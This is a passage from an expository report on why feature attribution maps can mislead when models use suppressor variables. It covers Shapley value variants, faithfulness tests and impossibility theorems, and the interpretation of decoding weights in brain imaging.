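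In most cases, the maps were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. The difference was clearest for the moving shapes, where more of the total importance fell outside the shape when the noise was smoothed. But on the linear problem, the three types of model were at least 99.9% accurate with smoothed noise, compared with 88% to 90% with independent noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed version. One would expect this if the models used neighbouring pixels to subtract the noise. Judging models by their maps would often mean preferring the less accurate one.

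Suppressors may not explain all of the poor results. A Laplace filter, which detects edges and uses no information about the model, beat nearly all the attribution methods on the moving shapes and the combination problem when the noise was smoothed. This may be partly because the edges of a shape stand out against smooth noise. Clark and colleagues warn that the moving shapes were more conspicuous than objects usually are in real images. They also found that models with similar accuracy could have very different maps, so a developer might reject one of two equally good networks because its map looked worse.

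The combination problem also reveals a difficulty with the statistical association property. In both classes, the T and the L are each added in half the images and subtracted in the other half. No single pixel is associated with the class, because only the two shapes together identify it. On a strict reading of the property, a method should therefore mark no pixels. The benchmark still counts the pixels in both shapes as important, because the researchers know they built the classes from those shapes. A hospital has no such knowledge about its X-rays. If it tests one feature at a time for association with the disease, it cannot distinguish a suppressor from a feature that is informative only in combination with others.

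PatternNet and PatternAttribution did very well on the linear images and best on the combination problem, but poorly on the moving shapes. According to Haufe and colleagues, newer methods such as PatternLocal have improved results on nonlinear benchmarks, though they satisfy the property only under certain conditions.

### How common suppressors are in real data

The researchers put the suppressors into these examples themselves, so if strong suppressors are rare in practice, most suspicious maps could still be good evidence of a flaw. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors "occur widely in real-world datasets", but give no count. They suggest lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the thing to be recognised as possible suppressors in images. Wilming, Budding and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is "hard to estimate"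 and may differ considerably between fields, and they do not claim that their figures hold universally.

*Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) traces the idea of a suppressor to the psychologist Paul Horst, who described it in educational research in 1941. The paper's example is the relationship between men's birth weight and their adult blood pressure. Some studies have found a weak negative correlation, and others a positive one. Heavier babies tend to become heavier adults, and heavier adults tend to have higher blood pressure.

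Tu and colleagues simulated data for 1,000 men, using values from published research and health surveys. They then predicted blood pressure from birth weight alone, from current weight alone, and from both together.

| Predictors | Change in predicted blood pressure per kg of birth weight | Variation in blood pressure explained |
|---|---|---|
| Birth weight | +1.9 mmHg | 1.1% |
| Current weight | – | 25.1% |
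| Both | −3.7 mmHg | 28.3% |

Birth weight alone explains almost none of the variation in blood pressure, but adding it to current weight improves the prediction by more than that small amount, because it removes some of the variation in current weight that is unrelated to blood pressure. Its coefficient also changes from positive to negative, so a doctor who read the combined model might conclude that heavier babies grow up to have lower blood pressure, when in these data their blood pressure is slightly higher.

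This example is probably closer to what an auditor would meet in practice than the two-feature classifier. Removing birth weight would reduce the variation explained from 28.3% to 25.1%, a real loss but much smaller than an increase in errors from 3% to 13%. By the formula that Tu and colleagues give, the combined model would explain about 34% if birth weight had no correlation with blood pressure and the other correlations stayed the same. The weak positive correlation therefore removes much of the benefit of including birth weight.

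The example also shows why a yes-or-no test of association may not be enough. The simulated correlation between birth weight and blood pressure is only about 0.1, but with 1,000 men it is statistically significant. A method that marks birth weight therefore does not violate the statistical association property, even though the model uses birth weight largely to adjust current weight. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will sometimes be somewhat correlated with the target, and that it is unclear what score such suppressors should get.

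*Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* (Knowlden, 2014) reports a survey of 224 mothers of children aged four to six. Knowlden asked how active each child had been the day before and how confident the mother was about encouraging activity. After he removed 18 outliers, his final model explained 22% of the variation in activity. The largest standardised weight in absolute value, −0.479, belonged to "emotional coping", the mother's confidence that she could help her child adjust to more activity and deal with any bad moods. The weights were 0.466 for the home environment and 0.372 for the mother's confidence that she could get her child to be active.

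Taken at face value, the negative weight would mean that children were less active when their mothers were better at helping them cope. Knowlden concluded instead that emotional coping was a suppressor for the mother's confidence that she could get her child to be active. The two scales measure similar kinds of confidence, so it is plausible that one removes noise from the other. But the study used a single convenience sample and self-reported data, and a weight can also have an unexpected sign by chance when two predictors overlap. Suppression is an easy explanation to offer after an awkward result, and a developer could misuse it to defend a flawed model.

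These cases show that suppression can plausibly occur in ordinary health data and can involve the factor with the largest weight in a model. They do not show what proportion of sound models have suspicious maps because of it. That proportion is likely to be higher where many features have the same noise, as neighbouring pixels and sensors do, than where a model uses a few unrelated measurements. Wilming, Budding and colleagues recommend that researchers in each field run simulations with realistic data in which the right answer is known. Researchers could estimate how often false alarms occur by training sound models on such data and having experts judge the maps.

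## The view that the map is right and the reader's inference is wrong

The two-feature classifier gives X₂ a weight of −1.01, so changing X₂ alone changes its output. If the purpose of an attribution map is to describe what the model computes, a map that marks X₂ is correct. The reader makes the mistake by taking the score as evidence that X₂ predicts the disease. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) separates explaining a model's prediction from explaining the target, and traces many disputes about attribution methods, including the one over how to calculate SHAP scores, to confusion between the two.

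### Two kinds of Shapley value

Calculating SHAP scores requires the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, so a method has to fill in values for the others. Interventional Shapley values fill them in from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, while conditional Shapley values use only values that tend to occur together with the known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives "marginal" and "observational", respectively, as other names for the two kinds, and describes the debate about when to use each as ongoing.

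The patient from the two-feature example had X₁ = 0.3 and X₂ = 1.1, and the model correctly leaned towards "healthy" with an output of −0.81. The two kinds of Shapley value start from these expected outputs:

| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ only | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| X₂ only | −1.11 | 0 |
| Both | −0.81 | −0.81 |

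The two calculations differ most in the row where only X₂ is known. The interventional calculation combines the high X₂ with ordinary values of X₁, which average zero, so the expected output drops to −1.11. The conditional calculation combines it with the high values of X₁ that usually accompany a high X₂, and the two cancel out. Averaging over both orders in which the features can become known gives interventional scores of 0.30 for X₁ and −1.11 for X₂, and conditional scores of −0.24 and −0.58. X₁ counts as evidence of health in the conditional scores because the two features share the credit for the correction, even though a reading of 0.3 on its own points weakly towards disease.

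Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional Shapley values with an even simpler example. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Interventional Shapley values assign the whole 0.5 to the first feature. Conditional Shapley values assign 0.25 to each feature, even though the model ignores the second, because learning that the second is 1 reveals that the first is 1 too.

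Janzing and colleagues regard this as an error. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the world outside the computer. To measure the effect of one input, it is enough to set that input to a value and let the others vary as they usually do, which is the interventional calculation. Lundberg and Lee had justified SHAP by the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional version the right quantity and warn against replacing it with a closer approximation of the conditional one.

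The main objection to interventional values is that computing them can require running the model on impossible cases, such as a person with a newborn's weight and a pensioner's age. The model has never seen such cases in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the application. They described interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data.

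Their example of the first kind was a bank loan. They trained a linear model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether an applicant would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the change this replacement causes. The experiment measured only the predicted risk, so it shows how an applicant could change the bank's decision but not how she could become less likely to default.

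For the second kind, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. But interventional values did about as well once they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

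They also trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, so its interventional score was zero. Its conditional score was nonzero because BMI is correlated with the features the model used. An auditor looking for hidden stand-ins for a protected attribute might want such a score, but a developer who saw it on a map could not remove BMI from the model, because the model did not use it.

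Neither kind of Shapley value prevents false alarms from suppressors. Even the version that is true to the data explains the model's output, which depends on X₂.

In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argue that researchers should develop explanations mainly for people who build and test models, to help them question a model, not justify it to users. They reject the idea that every prediction has one true explanation. If a map of a chest X-ray does not match the region an expert has outlined, the attribution method may be working correctly and the mismatch may reveal something about the model. They recommend using several methods together and comparing models that perform equally well but behave differently. A radiologist who has only one map and must make a yes-or-no decision cannot make these comparisons.

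### When a suppressor makes a model fragile

The best practical reason for marking X₂ is that the model can fail because of it. Its weights are optimal for the noise correlation in the training data, which was 0.8. Suppose that another clinic mounts the two sensors further apart, so that each picks up its own interference. The correlation falls, but the model still subtracts X₂ as before. If c is the correlation in training and r the correlation in use, the variance of the noise left in the output is

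s₁²(1 + c² − 2cr)

With c = 0.8 and s₁² = 0.8, as before, this gives the following accuracies.

| Noise correlation in use | Model with X₁ and X₂ | Model with X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| 0.6 | 91.2% | 86.8% |
| 0.4 | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.2 | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| 0 | 80.9% | 86.8% |
| −0.8 | 74.4% | 86.8% |

The model with both features keeps its advantage only while r is above c/2, which is 0.4 here. Below that, subtracting X₂ adds more noise than it removes. When r is −0.8, a high X₂ suggests that X₁ is too low, but the model lowers its output further.

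Dependence on a suppressor can therefore be a real risk, and an auditor may be right to worry about X₂. But she cannot tell from the map whether the model will be less accurate in a particular clinic. A patient's interventional scores depend on the weights, the patient's measurements and the average measurements, so they are the same in a clinic where the model is 96.9% accurate and in one where it is 80.9% accurate. To find out, she could measure X₁ and X₂ in a sample of the clinic's patients and check whether the two still rise and fall together as they did in the training data. She would not need to know which patients are ill, because the disease does not affect X₂.

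If she cannot measure this, the decision depends on how likely a change is. Suppose the correlation will either stay at 0.8 or drop to 0. Keeping X₂ raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by about 6 in the second, so keeping it gives higher expected accuracy if the chance that the correlation stays at 0.8 is above roughly 37%.

The activation pattern computed on the training data gives X₂ a score of zero, so it would not reveal this weakness. A map that marks X₂ is more useful to a developer who wants to know what could break the model.

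### Why faithfulness tests reward marking suppressors

Researchers often judge an attribution method by its faithfulness, or how well its maps reflect what the model computes. They usually test this by removing or altering the features that a map marks and measuring how far the model's performance drops. In pixel flipping, for example, the tester alters the highest-scoring pixels first and treats a steep drop as evidence that the map is faithful. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) deletes the marked features and trains a new model before measuring the drop.

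In the two-feature example, a map that marks X₂ passes all of these tests:

| What the tester does to X₂ | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9% |
| Replaces it with its average | 86.8% |
| Deletes it and retrains the model | 86.8% |
| Shuffles its values between patients | 80.9% |

Shuffling produces the same accuracy as a noise correlation of 0, because it breaks the link between X₂ and the noise in X₁. It exaggerates the importance of X₂, since the model loses the correction and also subtracts another patient's noise. According to the formulas of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, shuffling raises squared error by exactly twice as much as setting the weight of X₂ to zero.

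A map that left X₂ out would look unfaithful, although X₂ has no association with the disease. This is the right result for people who want a description of the function. Haufe and colleagues object that faithfulness tests, like the methods they assess, do not properly account for how the features depend on each other in the data. If a map has passed a faithfulness test, the radiologist has some reason to believe that the model responds to the marked tissue, but no reason yet to believe that the tissue is related to cancer.

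### What people want from a map

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant to identify the features a model uses, but reply that people use the maps for purposes that assume these features are associated with the target. A scientist who looks for unknown risk factors on a map wants features related to the disease, and a suppressor would mislead her. A bank customer who learns that a higher salary would change the model's decision will usually assume that it would also make him more likely to repay the loan. In intensive care, the same assumption could be dangerous, because reducing a symptom may improve the predicted outcome without changing the condition that causes it.

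They acknowledge that no single explanation can meet every need. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs, for example, needs to know which features the model uses but not how those features relate to the target.

The reply is convincing for scientific discovery and for choosing treatments, but less so for checking models, which is what the radiologist is doing. She would be wrong to conclude that X₂ is a sign of cancer or that the model has made a mistake by using it. But she needs to know what the model depends on, because the calculation above shows that the model can do worse than a simpler one when the noise changes. The statistical association property rules out a common misreading of maps, but in doing so it can remove information that a safety check needs.

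### How much a map reveals about the function

The claim that maps describe the function has a problem of its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether a feature's score allows a reader to infer how the output would respond if that feature changed somewhat. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline, or its average output if the baseline is a set of inputs.
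- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A hypothetical model that predicts illness from hours of sleep illustrates the difficulty. Its predicted risk is lowest at seven hours and equally high at five and nine. With five hours as the baseline, integrated gradients give a person who sleeps nine hours a score of zero, because the outputs at five and nine are the same. Yet her predicted risk would rise if she slept longer. Her score would also be zero for a model that ignored sleep. If a third model's predicted risk rose sharply between five and six hours and then stayed flat, her score would be high, although sleeping a little more or less would not change her predicted risk.

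Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the input. Suppose a reader uses only a feature's score to judge whether a model responds to that feature. Her sensitivity is the chance that she recognises a model that responds, and her specificity is the chance that she recognises one that does not, each measured on the model where she does worst. The two add up to at most 1, so she does no better than she would by tossing a coin.

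The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with different, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Moderately large neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models do not, so the theorem does not apply to the two-feature classifier. For that model, the score of X₂ correctly shows how the output responds to changes in X₂.

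The theorem concerns the worst case, so real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature of an input by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether its score revealed how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence about watermarks or tumours, because the researchers varied single pixels, and a network may well respond to a patch even if it hardly responds to any one pixel in it.

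*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents impossibility results for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

Interventional Shapley values still describe the function in the sense that Janzing and colleagues intended, because they are exact averages of what the model computes. But such an average does not establish how the model behaves near a particular input. A high score for the pixels under a watermark does not prove that small changes to them would affect the prediction, and a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the watermark. To test how the model responds to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the output. Pasting the source tag onto the picture of a Ferrari was a simple test of this kind.

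### Adding causal knowledge

The preprint *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) proposes a way to consider features together without marking suppressors. Its main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. Her reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate she ate, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus random noise. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is unrelated to the size of the breakfast.

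With a reading of 130, the chance that she has diabetes is over 99% if she ate 20 grams of carbohydrate and less than 0.1% if she ate 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. The conditional Shapley value for a large breakfast, calculated here for the diagnosis itself, is therefore negative. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The "cc" stands for causal context. The method still observes the feature it is scoring, but it imagines an experimenter who sets the other features, which form the context. For a feature X and a context S, it calculates

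E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the target, E is the expected value and do(S) means that the experimenter sets the features in S. It then averages this difference over all possible contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

If the experimenter fixes the patient's glucose at 130, neither breakfast nor diabetes can affect it. Knowing what she ate then reveals nothing about diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. If the experimenter sets the breakfast instead, glucose still depends on diabetes, and knowing what she ate makes the glucose reading more informative. The benefit of knowing the suppressor, breakfast, therefore counts towards the score for glucose. The intervention in this method changes the patient's body, whereas in interventional Shapley values it changes only the model's inputs.

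Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a score of zero if no causal route allows it to be associated with the target. Setting the other features removes the influences on them and so cannot create a new association. Features that matter only in combination can still get a score. If two independent features are each +1 or −1 and the target is their product, neither is associated with the target alone, but the method marks both. (The version in the preprint uses 0 and 1, and with those values each feature is in fact associated with the product.)

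To calculate these scores, a researcher needs a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others, and must assume that no unmeasured common causes are missing from it. She can then estimate the strength of each effect from ordinary data. Drawing the graph usually requires expert knowledge, although algorithms can find it in special cases, such as linear relations with noise that is not normally distributed. An earlier proposal, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), also uses a causal graph but explains the model's output instead of the target. Martin and Haufe find that it still gives breakfast a negative score.

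The cc-Shapley method has severe practical limits. With 20 features, each feature has more than 500,000 possible contexts, and each context requires two fitted models. The method also assumes that a variable means the same thing in every case, which is not true of a pixel in a mammogram. Its values describe how the features relate to the disease, so a clinic cannot use them to find out whether a particular model relies on a shortcut.

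### Where the two camps agree

Both sides accept that a good model may need a suppressor, and that a high attribution score for a suppressor is not evidence that it is linked to the disease. Neither view gives the radiologist a reason to reject a model just because its map marks tissue she considers irrelevant. Chen and colleagues, Biecek and Samek, and Haufe and colleagues also agree that no single method suits every purpose.

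Much of the dispute would disappear if features were independent. Chen and colleagues point out that interventional and conditional Shapley values would then be the same, and a suppressor would have no shared noise to remove. But neighbouring pixels in medical images are strongly correlated.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a map should mark suppressors, and the answer may depend on who reads the map. A developer testing what could break the model needs to see X₂, but a doctor who would take the mark for a sign of disease is better off without it.

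## Brain imaging: reading the weights of a decoding model

A decoding model predicts a stimulus, a task or a diagnosis from brain signals. Many neuroscientists have also read its weights as a map of the brain areas involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that such a map can be badly misleading even when the predictions are as good as possible.

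How much this matters depends on the user. An engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs accurate predictions, wherever in the brain the signal comes from, but a surgeon needs to know where she can cut without damaging a brain function. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights could cut in the wrong places and miss the right ones.

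### Why brain signals share noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Electrical activity spreads as it travels through the head, so each electrode picks up a mixture of many sources, and neighbouring electrodes pick up similar mixtures. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. It avoids this blurring, but head movements and heartbeats still affect many voxels at once. Haufe and colleagues also count every brain process other than the one under study as noise, so even perfect equipment would record a lot of noise.

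A decoding model has only one weight per channel with which to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, so neither the size nor the sign of a weight reliably shows how the channel's activity relates to the signal. For example, a channel may get a negative weight even though its activity rises with the signal.

Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a measurement from an unaffected region to subtract noise. Common attribution methods may mark both regions. A doctor who trusts the model may then conclude that the second region is diseased too, and a surgeon might operate on it. If the doctor knows that the second region is healthy, she may instead discard the model as faulty. Removing the measurement from that region would make the predictions worse, because the model could no longer subtract the noise.

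The same mistake can happen with points in time. Suppose a model has to tell whether a person has just seen a picture, using brain activity from before and after the picture may have appeared. The best model may subtract the earlier activity from the later to remove the person's baseline, which gives the earlier activity a large weight. A reader might take this weight as evidence that the brain anticipates the picture. Another reader might decide that the answer has leaked into the data, and discard a sound model.

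### Turning weights into an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues call a decoding model a backward model, because it goes from the measurements back to the signal. A forward model describes how strongly each channel picks up the signal. With x for the measurements and ŝ for the decoder's output, the two models are

ŝ = Wᵀx (backward)

x = Aŝ + ε (forward)

W contains the decoder's weights and A contains the activation pattern. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the output. Multiplying the forward model by ŝ and averaging over the data therefore removes ε and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = A · Cov(ŝ). Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the channels, Cov(x, ŝ) also equals Cov(x) · W. Combining the two gives

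A = Cov(x) · W · Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

Cov(x) is a table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together, and it supplies the information about shared noise that the weights lack. If the decoder has a single output, Cov(ŝ) is a number, and the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the output. Researchers can interpret the weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they hardly ever are in brain recordings.

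The simplest case has two channels, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Suppose that s has a variance of 1 and that d is independent of s and has a variance of 4. Then x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying Cov(x) by the weights gives

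x₁: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

x₂: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The output has a variance of 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and the activation pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal.

The pattern is this clean only because the decoder is perfect. For decoders that subtract too little of x₂, the formula gives the following results.

| Weights | Share of the output's variance that is signal | Activation pattern, scaled so that x₁ is 1 |
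|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 20% | (1, 0.80) |
| (1, −0.5) | 50% | (1, 0.67) |
| (1, −0.9) | 96% | (1, 0.29) |
| (1, −1) | 100% | (1, 0) |

The decoder that ignores x₂ has the least suspicious weights but the worst output and the most suspicious pattern. Its output still contains the disturbance, which also appears in x₂, so the output and x₂ vary together. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking a decoder's accuracy on new data before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

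An engineer who wants to use one fewer electrode may make the opposite mistake to the surgeon's and drop x₂ because its entry in the perfect decoder's pattern is zero. That would take him from the last row of the table to the first.

### Tests on simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. Wilming and colleagues later adapted this design for their artificial images. In both, the signal was on the left, and the upper right corner contained only a distractor and other noise. Haufe's team trained three versions of a linear classifier on each of 100 datasets and compared several maps with the true signal pattern.

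| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, with a penalty that favours using few channels | 0.65 |
| Weights, with a penalty on large weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96–0.99 |
| Activation patterns of the three classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |

All three classifiers gave large weights to the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These weights appeared consistently across datasets, so a significance test would not have ruled them out. Forcing the classifier to use few channels did not eliminate them. A reader who knew that the signal was on the left might have rejected all three classifiers because of these weights, even though the weights helped the classifiers remove the distractor.

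The EEG demonstration used five minutes of recordings from one person, who sat in a parked car with his eyes closed. The researchers extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm, a wave of 8 to 13 cycles per second that is prominent during rest. For each component, they looked for the single electrical source in the brain that would best explain the activation pattern, and the one that would best explain the weights. The patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the voltages their sources would produce on the scalp, but the weights correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. The sources calculated from the patterns were in the motor and visual areas, where earlier research had located these rhythms. The sources calculated from the weights were all at the surface of the brain, and would have been in the skull or skin if the search had included them.

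Three of the five components came from the back of the head, but their largest weights were at central electrodes. A researcher who relied on the weights would have attributed visual rhythms to the wrong part of the brain. Nobody knew the true sources in this recording, but only the patterns were physically plausible.

The fMRI demonstration combined scans with recordings from an electrode in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque, and used a method that finds the combination of voxels most closely correlated with the electrical activity. The largest weights were in the right place, around the electrode, and at the right delay of about five seconds. But the weights looked noisy, whereas the activation pattern was smooth, followed the layers of the cortex and showed a later dip in the response at about 15 seconds. In this case, relying on the weights would have made the conclusion less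 clear but would not have reversed it.

Misleading weights are a more serious problem in some datasets than in others. Simulations based on real recordings from the surface of the brain suggest that irrelevant channels do not always receive weight, and that in most cases they are unlikely to receive a large one. A large weight on an unexpected channel may still be worth investigating, but it does not justify discarding the decoder.

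### What an activation pattern leaves open

For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target. Anyone could calculate these covariances without training a decoder, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder adds nothing to the interpretation in this case. If the fit penalizes the weights, the pattern is no longer exactly proportional to the covariances.

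An activation pattern also cannot separate brain processes that occur together. If a memory task makes people move their eyes, the pattern will include channels that pick up eye movements as well as those that reflect memory. The data alone do not show whether the task and the eye movements are naturally linked or whether the link results from poor experimental design. If patients move more than healthy volunteers in the scanner, voxels affected by movement will vary with the diagnosis and appear in the pattern. A decoder that relies on these voxels may have learned a shortcut, but in the pattern they would look like part of the signal.

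Large artefacts can also cause problems, because covariance grows with the size of a channel's fluctuations. A strong artefact that is only slightly related to the target may therefore outweigh a weak neural signal that tracks it closely. Haufe and colleagues suggest using correlations here, although these did worse in their simulation. Another option is a searchlight analysis, which trains a separate decoder on the small volume around each voxel and maps the decoders' accuracies. High accuracy indicates that there is information about the target somewhere in that volume, whatever the decoder's weights are.

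Researchers who predict behaviour from functional connectivity (how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together) have adopted the transformation. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* explains the need for it with a version of the X₁ = Y − X₂ example, where Y is a behaviour score and X₂ is a connection that consists only of head motion. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses a similar example and reports covariances with the predicted scores, averaged over 40 splits of the data.

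### The dispute over childhood maltreatment

In *Examination of the association between exposure to childhood maltreatment and brain structure*, Price, Albaugh and colleagues (2021) trained a model to identify which of 384 people aged 18 to 21 had been maltreated as children. They used an elastic net, a linear model with penalties that shrink the weights and set many to zero. Its features included the thickness and surface area of brain regions, but also socioeconomic status, cognitive performance, mental health symptoms, age, gender and scanning site. They concluded that the brain regions the model selected overlapped with regions linked to mental illness in adults who had been maltreated, and that this overlap offered insight into how these illnesses develop.

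In *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) objected that because the model also included other variables, nobody could tell how well the brain measurements alone predicted maltreatment. The maltreated group had a lower socioeconomic status and more mental health symptoms, so these variables could account for most of the model's performance. They also pointed out that a brain region could have a large weight merely because it was a suppressor. They asked for a model with only brain variables, and for evidence that its results held across scanning sites, ages and genders.

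The original researchers replied that they had selected the regions by combining 500 models. They agreed that weights do not measure the strength of an association, and said they had interpreted only which features the model included. In a new analysis, they first subtracted from each brain measurement the part that the non-brain variables could predict. A model using only these adjusted measurements had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for the original set of brain and non-brain variables. When they compared the adjusted model with 250,000 alternatives built from other features, it scored 0.81 and the alternatives averaged 0.67.

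The new analysis is the best part of the reply, because it tests whether the brain measurements can predict maltreatment on their own. It would be more convincing on people whose data had played no part in choosing the regions. The point about inclusion is weaker, because an elastic net can include a region for being a suppressor. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, a penalty that removed most channels still kept the misleading ones. The adjusted model may also contain suppressors, so its score supports a link between maltreatment and the set of regions, but not between maltreatment and each region.

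Winter and colleagues also overreached when they concluded, from the nonzero weights of scanning site and age, that these confounding variables must be responsible for part of the model's performance. A weight cannot show this, by their own argument about suppression. Scanners differ slightly in how thick they make the cortex appear, so a good model may need the site to correct the thickness measurements even if maltreatment is equally common at every site. Rejecting the model because it used the site could have been a mistake. They would have needed to compare the rate of maltreatment across sites to find out.

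Neither side's way of handling such variables is guaranteed to improve predictions. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, trained models on brain scans from samples in which gender was linked to a cognitive test score, or scanning site to age. They then tested the models on samples without that link. Subtracting the variable's influence from the scans made predictions no more accurate overall than ignoring the variable did, and adding the variable as a feature made them less accurate. The researchers treat gender or site as a confound only if its link with the target differs between the training sample and the population in which the model will be used.

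Later evidence has made the anatomical claim more doubtful. In *Gray matter correlates of childhood maltreatment lack replicability*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2025) looked across the brain for associations between gray matter and maltreatment in several groups of participants, and failed to replicate them. The team includes the researchers who wrote the 2021 critique, so it is not neutral, and the study did not directly test the original model. But the model's value as a predictor is separate from its value as a guide to anatomy. A clinic could use it to identify people at risk even if none of the selected regions had anything to do with maltreatment, though a neuroscientist could not then base a sound theory on those regions.

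### Do the weights stay the same?

A simple check on a brain map is to split the participants in half, train a model on each half and compare the two maps. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, found that the maps agreed poorly. When they changed how finely they divided the brain into regions, more accurate predictions came with less reliable maps.

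Chen (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, obtained more reliable maps with activation patterns and 2,600 participants. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two maps are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.75 for cognitive scores, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The patterns were much more reliable than the original weights, and scores that the models predicted more accurately tended to have more reliable patterns. The trade-off that Tian and Zalesky reported is therefore not universal.

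Weights can be unstable even in a good model. Suppose two connections have almost identical values. A model can put all its weight on the first, all on the second, or half on each, and make nearly the same predictions. Small differences between the two halves of the data determine which of these solutions each model finds. The activation pattern is nearly the same in all three cases, because both connections vary with the model's output. A reviewer who saw only the weights might discard one or both models because their maps disagreed.

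Chen showed mathematically that a map must be reliable to estimate feature importance accurately, but that a reliable map can be wrong. For example, the weights in the upper right corner of the simulated grid reappeared in every dataset but were still inaccurate.

Changing the analysis can alter a map as much as changing the sample. *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features* repeated an earlier attempt to predict the severity of patients' symptoms and found relatively little overlap between its important features and the original study's, especially among those from brain images. In 2026 research that Moriarty described for Yale, Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues examined the connections that researchers usually discard before training. Using data from more than 12,000 people and 13 outcomes, they found that models using only these connections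 still made significant predictions but pointed to different brain systems.

This makes a missing region as hard to interpret as a highlighted one. A psychiatrist may doubt a model of depression that leaves out a region she considers essential, but the region's information may be available from other connections. A researcher who reports only the top connections as the basis of depression may be making a false anatomical claim from an accurate model.

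### Neural networks and artificial lesions

The formula for activation patterns applies to linear decoders, but the underlying problem also affects neural networks. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

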